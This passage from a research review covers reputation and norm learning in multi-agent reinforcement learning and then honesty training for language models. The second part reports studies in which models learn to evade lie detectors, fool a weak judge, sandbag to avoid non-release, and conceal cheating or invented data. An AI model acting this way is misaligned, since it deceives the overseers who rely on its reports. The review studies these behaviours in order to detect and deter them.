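Earlier experiments avoided part of this problem by giving agents the rules or a motive to enforce them. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to forage where some berries were poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble learning to avoid it. They learned more easily when eating those berries was taboo and other agents punished those who ate them, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

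A second taboo, on a harmless berry, also helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the rules, probably because it gave them more practice. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the harmless taboo improved results in the middle stages of learning. The researchers chose the taboos, so the agents learned to enforce and obey rules, but not to choose them.

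Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn the rules too. Agents could zap one another with a punishing beam, and all of them could see a record of who had zapped whom and who had held back. Each agent used this record to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to punish it. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance early in training therefore grew into norms. In two collective tasks, these norms reduced free-riding and raised the agents' rewards, though a group could also settle on a norm worse than the alternatives.

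Each agent's colour changed according to its recent behaviour, so an agent that broke a rule couldn't hide it, even from agents that hadn't been watching.

### Three designs from 2026

Later designs used scores and gossip instead of the beam. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called COOPER. Lin and colleagues' method is called the reciprocity gradient. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) studies how opinions spread when agents' contacts keep changing.

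| Design | Who learns | Rules for judging others | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COOPER | One agent or all of them | Learned | Game payoff |
| Reciprocity gradient | One agent among fixed ones | Learned by that agent, fixed for the rest | Game payoff |
| Gossip Agents | All agents | Fixed | Game payoff plus reputation |

### COOPER: learning to judge and to act together

In COOPER, each of ten agents keeps a score from −1 to 1 for every other agent, starting at zero. In each round, each agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. It then meets a random partner and decides whether to help, based on the partner's score and an estimate of its own reputation. Helping lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 and raises the partner's by 0.5. Afterwards, the agent revises the partner's score using what both did in their last two meetings.

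The agents are not told that a high score is good. Training adjusts the policy to increase its reward from the game and passes the same learning signal back to the steps that produce the scores, so a way of scoring spreads if it leads to decisions that bring more reward. The agents also get a small bonus for trying varied actions. When a single learner joins agents that already have a norm, an extra term in the training objective pulls its scores towards its neighbours', but Song and colleagues switched this term off when all the agents learned together.

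In the first experiment, one learner interacted with nine agents that helped only those with good reputations. It learned to keep helping until they helped it, and they then began to help one another. In a mixed group, the learner helped unconditional cooperators slightly less than it helped the others. It exploited these agents because they didn't judge it, but only a little, since news of its behaviour could reach agents that did.

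When all ten agents learned from scratch with COOPER, they cooperated 73 per cent of the time on a network where a few agents had many connections. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could not learn scores and ended up defecting. COOPER also did better than LR2, a 2025 method by Tianyu Ren and colleagues that builds reputation into the reward.

COOPER's success depended heavily on the setting. With the same number of training steps, cooperation fell to 40 per cent among 30 agents and 34 per cent among 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip took too long to reach everyone in the larger groups. Among ten agents, starting all scores at 1 instead of 0 reduced cooperation to 38 per cent. Removing gossip also reduced cooperation, and cooperation never emerged when agents couldn't revise scores from their own experience.

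### What the learned scores mean

The scores don't seem to measure good conduct, at least where every agent is connected to every other. In Song and colleagues' summary of the learned rule, an agent lowers its score for a partner by about 1 when it helps that partner and raises the score by about 1 when it refuses. Agents help partners who score above −0.3 and refuse those below −0.6.

Two such agents start with scores of zero, so both help and earn 0.2 each. Both scores then fall to −1, so both refuse in the next round and earn nothing, which returns the scores to zero. They cooperate every other round and earn an average of 0.1 per round.

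Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. They show that an agent gains nothing by refusing once when it should have helped. But an agent does gain by always refusing. Its partner's score for it depends only on what the partner itself did last, so the partner keeps helping every other round. The constant refuser alternates between getting 0.5 and zero, averaging 0.25, while its partner loses 0.15 per round.

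The summary leaves out gossip and the effect of an agent's own reputation, either of which might make constant refusal less profitable in the full system. But under the rule as stated, agents take turns without holding anyone to account, so high cooperation among COOPER agents is weak evidence that they have learned to recognise cheats.

### The reciprocity gradient: tracing the effects of a good deed

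Lin and colleagues train one agent among others whose strategies never change. In their version of the donation game, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1, and in most of the experiments the recipient gains ten times what the donor loses. The recipient then adds a number from 0 to 1 to the donor's public record.

The reputation numbers mean nothing to the learner at first, but the fixed agents already treat high numbers as good. The learner therefore has to discover an existing convention, which is easier than establishing one in a group where no agent has a reason to respond to reputation.

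Its reward is the ordinary payoff from the game. To find out whether giving more would increase that payoff, the learner traces the effect through the other agents. For a single later gift, the extra payoff per unit given is

b × (change in rating per unit given) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in the gift per unit of reputation).

Giving slightly more benefits the learner when the product of the last three terms, summed over all later gifts, exceeds c/b. With b = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.1. The learner can't see the other agents' inner workings, so it models each one from its public actions and ratings and uses the models to calculate these effects.

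In the main test, one fixed agent gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were good, and another never gave anything. Over 20 runs, the learner earned an average of 99 per cent of a benchmark for full cooperation. It learned to give to recipients with good reputations, and to rate generous donors more highly than stingy ones. Three standard algorithms that learn only from sampled rewards earned 69 to 80 per cent, because they treated everyone alike. LR2 also failed to learn a policy that distinguished between partners.

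The method was less reliable against two agents that used stern judging. The learner discriminated between recipients in only seven of ten runs, even after 100 practice episodes of random giving.

Truthful ratings also depended on meeting the same agents again. When each donor met each recipient only once, the learner's earnings in the main test fell to 80 per cent of the benchmark, and in all seven runs it ended up giving every donor the same rating. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a much weaker learning signal for ratings. The signal is probably weak because a recipient gains little from rating a donor that will never give to it again, which was also true of the witnesses in ALIGN.

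### Gossip Agents: adding reputation to the reward

One of Wu's two games is a prisoner's dilemma for 15 agents, which are randomly assigned to tables of five in each of 1,000 rounds. Each agent makes a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applies to everyone else at its table. Its payoff is the average of its results against the other four, scored as in CoopEval (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner).

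Agents form opinions by a fixed rule. An agent raises its opinion of anyone it sees cooperate and lowers its opinion of anyone who defects while it cooperates, but it makes no judgement when both defect. Agents then average their opinions with those of nearby agents, or with everyone's. An agent's reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the recent average of the others' opinions of it, and the program adds this number to the agent's reward in every round.

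Agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, whether gossip travelled a short way or reached the whole group. Agents in the comparison group, which had neither the bonus nor any information about reputation, consistently defected.

In the other game, Harvest, ten agents gather apples that stop growing back in places where agents have eaten them all. Agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. An agent loses standing if another agent sees it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. It gains standing by leaving one of those last apples alone.

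Agents collected more than 110 apples each with reputation and about 50 without it. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the most apples but also the most unequal shares. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole group and had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gain without making shares less equal.

### Does rewarding reputation assume the result?

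In Wu's prisoner's dilemma, the bonus is enough to make cooperation pay even if no agent treats a partner with a good reputation any better. Suppose a share x of the other agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and nobody gossips. A constant cooperator earns 2x from the game and has a reputation of 1. A constant defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, but its reputation is −x, because only cooperators think badly of it. The totals are

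2x + 1 for the cooperator, and

1 + 2x − x = 1 + x for the defector.

Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by x, so an agent does better by cooperating as soon as anyone else does. Gossip widens the gap, because defectors then adopt some of the cooperators' bad opinion of other defectors. The result shows that agents will cooperate when the program rewards them enough for a good reputation, but it doesn't show that such a reputation would bring them enough help to be worth having.

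Wu's comparison can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing reputations, because the agents without the bonus also couldn't see anyone's reputation. A third group that could see reputations but received only the game's payoff would help.

The Harvest results are less circular because Wu counted apples, not the reputation bonus. But a perfect reputation earns an agent a reward of 1 per step, as much as eating an apple every step, and the rules for gaining that reputation specify how to conserve apples, so it isn't surprising that agents conserved more.

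Lin and colleagues make the same objection to LR2, saying that it hard-codes the claim that a high reputation is beneficial. According to its paper, LR2 multiplies an agent's payoff by a factor that rises with its reputation. Song and colleagues point out that this increases losses as well as gains. In COOPER's donation game, an agent that helps and gets nothing back would lose 0.3 if its reputation is perfect but only 0.15 if it is neutral, so a good reputation could discourage helping. This criticism may not apply to LR2's published code, which by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff.

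A reputation bonus can still be a sensible way to train cooperative agents if the raters are accurate. People also seem to care about their reputation beyond the benefits it brings, and evolution may have given them that motive because it was usually advantageous. But the bonus rewards good ratings however an agent gets them, so an agent that could fool its raters would receive the full bonus, much as a model trained against a lie detector can get its reward by fooling the detector.

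### Can these agents lie?

Wu's agents can't lie about one another, because the program averages their actual opinions. COOPER's agents normally share their true scores too. In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues let the agents manipulate the scores they shared, and cooperation fell from 73 to 47 per cent. The test shows that false gossip can reduce cooperation, but not whether liars earned more, because Song and colleagues report only the overall rate of cooperation.

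The reciprocity gradient provides better evidence about what training rewards, since the learner can send any rating and chooses the ones that increase its payoff. In one experiment, the other agents rated donors by exactly how much they gave, and gave more to recipients with better reputations. The learner learned to assign everyone the top rating regardless of what they had done. This false praise increased the learner's payoff because inflated reputations led to more giving throughout the group, including to the learner.

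Stricter judges may have encouraged more accurate ratings. Lin and colleagues report in one place that, when the other agents used simple standing or stern judging, the learner's ratings closely followed how much donors gave. Elsewhere they describe its best response in the same experiments as a constant rating, so it is unclear how informative the ratings were.

The learner also profited from a good reputation it didn't fully deserve. It played a prisoner's dilemma against two fixed agents that used stern judging, where mutual cooperation yielded 3 and defecting against a cooperator yielded 5. The learner averaged 3.62, so it must have defected against cooperators in at least 31 per cent of rounds. It defected while its reputation was still good, before the victim's report could lower it. The fixed agents couldn't learn to expect this, so the result doesn't show whether the strategy would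 last among partners that also adapt.

None of the three designs lets an agent disguise what it did to its partner. A COOPER agent sees whether its partner helped, and a recipient in Lin and colleagues' game knows how much it received. In Harvest, an agent could escape blame by emptying a patch where nobody is watching, but Wu doesn't report whether any did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that could help less and hide it, like the tactical deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model.

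Song and colleagues suggest that agents could keep a trust score for each neighbour and lower it when the neighbour's gossip doesn't match what they later see. Vervets do something similar when they stop responding to a caller that has given false alarms. Nobody has tested the idea in COOPER. A simple trust score, like a rating built on many small jobs, also wouldn't stop an agent from saving its lies for when it has the most to gain.

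## Lie detectors and honesty rewards in language-model training

A company that trains a language model can look inside the agent it is judging, which a COOPER agent can't do. Some lie detectors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, and estimate whether the answer is deceptive. On familiar material, these detectors are far more accurate than people, who do little better than chance. The worry is that training rewards any answer that gets past the detector, whether it is honest or a lie the detector misses.

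### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with some background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. A cheap labeller prefers the lie, but a detector sends suspicious answers to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth. They simulated the labellers by giving an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The points determined how often each answer was preferred over the other, and the model learned from these preferences.

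If the detector catches every lie with the same probability p, a lie earns 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, on average. The truth earns 1, so by the deterrence condition, lying should earn less than telling the truth once p is above one third. Every detector in the table has a catch rate well above one third.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
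|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A typical lie from the original data would have earned only 0.29 against the 57 per cent detector, yet the model learned to lie almost all the time because training favours the lies that the detector tends to miss. Suppose the detector catches half of a model's lies 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Lying looks like a bad choice on average, since the detector catches 50 per cent of lies overall. But the easily caught lies earn −0.7 and the others earn 1.7, so training makes the others more common until the detector catches only about one lie in ten. Deceivers in the evolutionary models would also become harder to catch if their skill could vary.

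A more accurate detector leaves fewer lies that earn reward, and exploration during training helps a model find those that remain. GRPO explores by having the model write several answers to each question and learn from their scores. With GRPO, more than 85 per cent of answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. DPO uses pairs of answers written in advance, and it kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

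Cundy and Gleave also penalised the GRPO model for drifting away from its fairly honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies.

Some of this honesty depends on training being imperfect. GRPO relies on a reward model, a second program that learns to score answers from the labellers' choices. When Cundy and Gleave used one that predicted the points more accurately, deception generally increased. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models lied less, although Cundy and Gleave's result might suggest the reverse. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies in the original data, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers in a model with 1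 billion weights to 14 per cent in one with 405 billion. This is partly because the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began. To count undetected lies, the researchers set the detector to flag only answers it rated as almost certainly lies, so the setting used in training might have caught some of those it missed.

False alarms were a bigger problem when the detector was trained on a different dataset. For Qwen models, catching 90 per cent of lies meant flagging more than 30 per cent of truthful answers. In the standard design, this only wastes the expensive labeller's time, since a truthful answer still earns 1. A cheaper version gives every flagged answer −1. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of truthful answers, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2f on average, and p has to exceed (1 + 2f)/3 for honesty to earn more than lying. At f = 0.3, this threshold rises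 from 33 to 53 per cent. The cheaper version still did about as well as the standard design in the experiments with very accurate detectors.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that penalising detected deception directly in coding tasks can also produce honest models, if the penalty is large enough and the model stays close enough to its starting point. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes five runs in which honesty about unanswerable logic questions fell for about 30 training steps before recovering, so a developer who stopped early could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

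### Peer prediction

A lie detector has to learn from examples already labelled true or false, but peer prediction needs no labels. It scores a report by how well it helps predict other reports on the same question, since honest observers of the same facts should give related reports.

In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) describe in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a model called the expert estimates how likely model B was to give the answer it gave. It then makes a new estimate after seeing model A's answer. A's score is

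ln P(B's answer given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and A and B each independently believe the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If both are honest, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. The expert first gives a 50 per cent chance to each answer B might give, then, after seeing A's answer, gives an 82 per cent chance that B's will match it. A scores ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if B agrees and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 if B doesn't.

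| What A does while B is honest | How often they agree | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 82% | 0.22 |
| Says nothing informative | – | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | −0.26 |
| Always gives the opposite answer | 18% | −0.75 |

Honesty does best here, and nobody needs to know the right answer. But if A and B both give the opposite of what they believe, they still agree 82 per cent of the time and still score 0.22. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium scores higher, but this does not rule out a dishonest one that scores the same.

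Peer prediction also works better than rewarding agreement when a model holds an unpopular view. Suppose 90 per cent of models answer yes to a question, and a model that believes the answer is no expects 30 per cent of the others to share its view. A reward for agreement would encourage it to say yes. Under peer prediction, an honest no raises the expert's estimate that another model will say no from 10 to 30 per cent and earns 0.15 on average, while a false yes earns −0.06. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) sets out a general way to design such payments, based on how much information one person's report carries about another's.

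Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They first made it less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on the ratings of a much larger judge, with 7 billion weights, worked less well.

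A small expert can work well because it can't predict the answers on its own and so relies more on the other models' responses. In separate tests, models that rated answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

The training result is encouraging, but the training used DPO, which gave the model little chance to explore answers that might score well without being true. Three of the four models that supplied the answers also had no instruction to deceive. In another test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive. A smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

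The scores are also unreliable for single questions. The honest model outscored its deceptive counterpart on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models involved. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56), so high scores tended to go with wrong answers. Models that share a misconception can predict one another very well.

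*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score for models that judge another model's answers. For each pair of judges, the method counts the answers that both mark right (a), only the first marks right (b), only the second marks right (c), and both mark wrong (d). It calculates ad − bc separately for two sets of questions and multiplies the results. A judge can't earn a reward by marking every answer right, because ad and bc are then both zero.

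A judge that reverses all its marks changes the sign of both results, which leaves their product the same. A consistent liar therefore gets the same reward as an honest judge. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges stay close to a truthful starting point, much as the drift penalty kept Cundy and Gleave's models close to theirs. Without changing the models' weights, their method did more than 10 per cent better than existing methods on tests of factual accuracy.

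Similar rewards may also encourage people to admit misconduct. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a survey in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices slightly more often when told that such a scoring rule would reward them for telling the truth.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published a way to reward language models for admitting when they have cheated. After completing a task, the model writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did it, and anything it was unsure about. Another model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward for the task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers to turn themselves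 in.

Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission with probability v and a false denial with probability d. Admitting is better whenever

v > d.

Even when a judge accepts half of all false denials, a model that cheated will earn more on average by admitting it if the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect this condition to be met often, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and the judge only has to check it. If admitting also reduced the task reward by c, measured in confession rewards, the condition would become v − c > d, where v is the share of honest admissions the judge accepts and d is the share of false denials it accepts. With v = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the model would earn more by denying once c was above 0.4.

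OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the confessions and a writing task with strict word counts. The model learned to fool the judge about the word counts, so the judge missed more and more failures. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all the model's failures.

In a later run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. Training made the model more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail a requirement, and less likely to say that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. This is useful, but the confessions may have become more thorough rather than more honest. A better test of honesty would start with a model that knowingly denies what it has done.

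The results also varied between tests. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model read that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50 per cent. Its confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. An overseer would probably care more about the motive than the wrong answers.

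Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A false report of no faults may also be hard to catch, because the judge has to search the whole answer for faults, whereas to check an admission it only has to verify one. On difficult tasks, d could therefore be high for omissions even if v is high for admissions. A model that explored enough might learn what it can safely leave out.

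Models may also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model admitted to four kinds of bias or misbehaviour that it had not been trained to exhibit, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of its answers, confesses in 90 per cent of those cases and confesses falsely in 20 per cent of the others, only about one confession in five is true. If the false-confession rate is 2.5 per cent instead, about two in three are true. Rewarding confessions only when they are accurate should help, if the judge can recognise false ones.

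### Teaching models to admit lies

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models on short dialogues in which the model gave a false answer half the time and then admitted it when asked. The models later revealed hidden objectives unrelated to the dialogues. Questioning them scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), compared with 0 for models without this training.

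Training models to admit false answers also taught them to give false answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li gave similarly trained models factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, and the trained models got 48 per cent wrong. When the researchers trained on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones, the figure fell to 11 per cent, but the model became much less likely to admit errors when its instructions told it to conceal them.

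*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that work.

### When training ignores admissions

Most training rewards success at a task and ignores whether the model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure. At the start, the model tended to admit failed attempts, a habit the reward neither encouraged nor punished directly. By the end, the 20 versions solved 34 to 49 per cent of the puzzles but admitted 26 to 90 per cent of their failures.

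In one test, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random sampling of answers. The share of failures that the resulting models admitted ranged from 11 to 88 per cent. A developer who tested only one of these models could therefore badly misjudge what the procedure usually produces.

Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point on failed attempts roughly halved the variation between runs. In this small model, the penalty had little effect on the average rate of admission, and the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion weights, the same penalty also reduced false claims of success from 27 to 14 per cent of failures. Rewarding admissions directly can increase them, but only if the model still makes some for the reward to reinforce.

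Models that cheat often don't disclose it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents running on five models cheated in 467 coding tasks. They disclosed the cheating at least partly in 55 per cent of cases. In 34 per cent, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the problem, but its report to the user left it out or was misleading.

### Punishing lies or making admission safe

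Suppose a model has already cheated. Hiding it earns 10 if nobody finds out and −5 if somebody does, while admitting it earns A. Hiding it pays while

p < (10 − A)/15.

If the model loses the whole reward by admitting that it cheated, A is zero and the detector has to catch two-thirds of concealed cheating. If the model keeps all 10, as in the confessions design, it gains nothing by hiding the cheating, even if the detector is very poor. Letting the model keep its reward when it admits cheating is therefore most useful where lies are hardest to detect.

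The drawback is that cheating can still earn more reward than honest work. If honest work earns 4, a model does better by cheating and confessing, and training on the task will favour that. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it. Developers could use confessions to fix the tests that models have learned to cheat on, but this would remove only the cheating that models admit to. Developers would still need another way to find the rest.

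Punishing misconduct more heavily makes cheating less attractive but also gives a model more reason to hide it, unless the extra penalty applies only to concealment. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had invented data it couldn't find and hidden the fabrication until someone asked directly. Li Jia reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the company was strengthening penalties for manipulating rewards and deceiving users.

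A compromise is to reduce the reward for admitted cheating to just below the reward for honest work, which removes the incentive to cheat and confess. If admitting earns 3 and honest work earns 4, the detector has to catch 47 per cent of concealed cheating, compared with 67 per cent if admitting earned nothing. But it has to catch that share of the lies the model learns to tell during training, which may be much harder to detect than the lies it told before.
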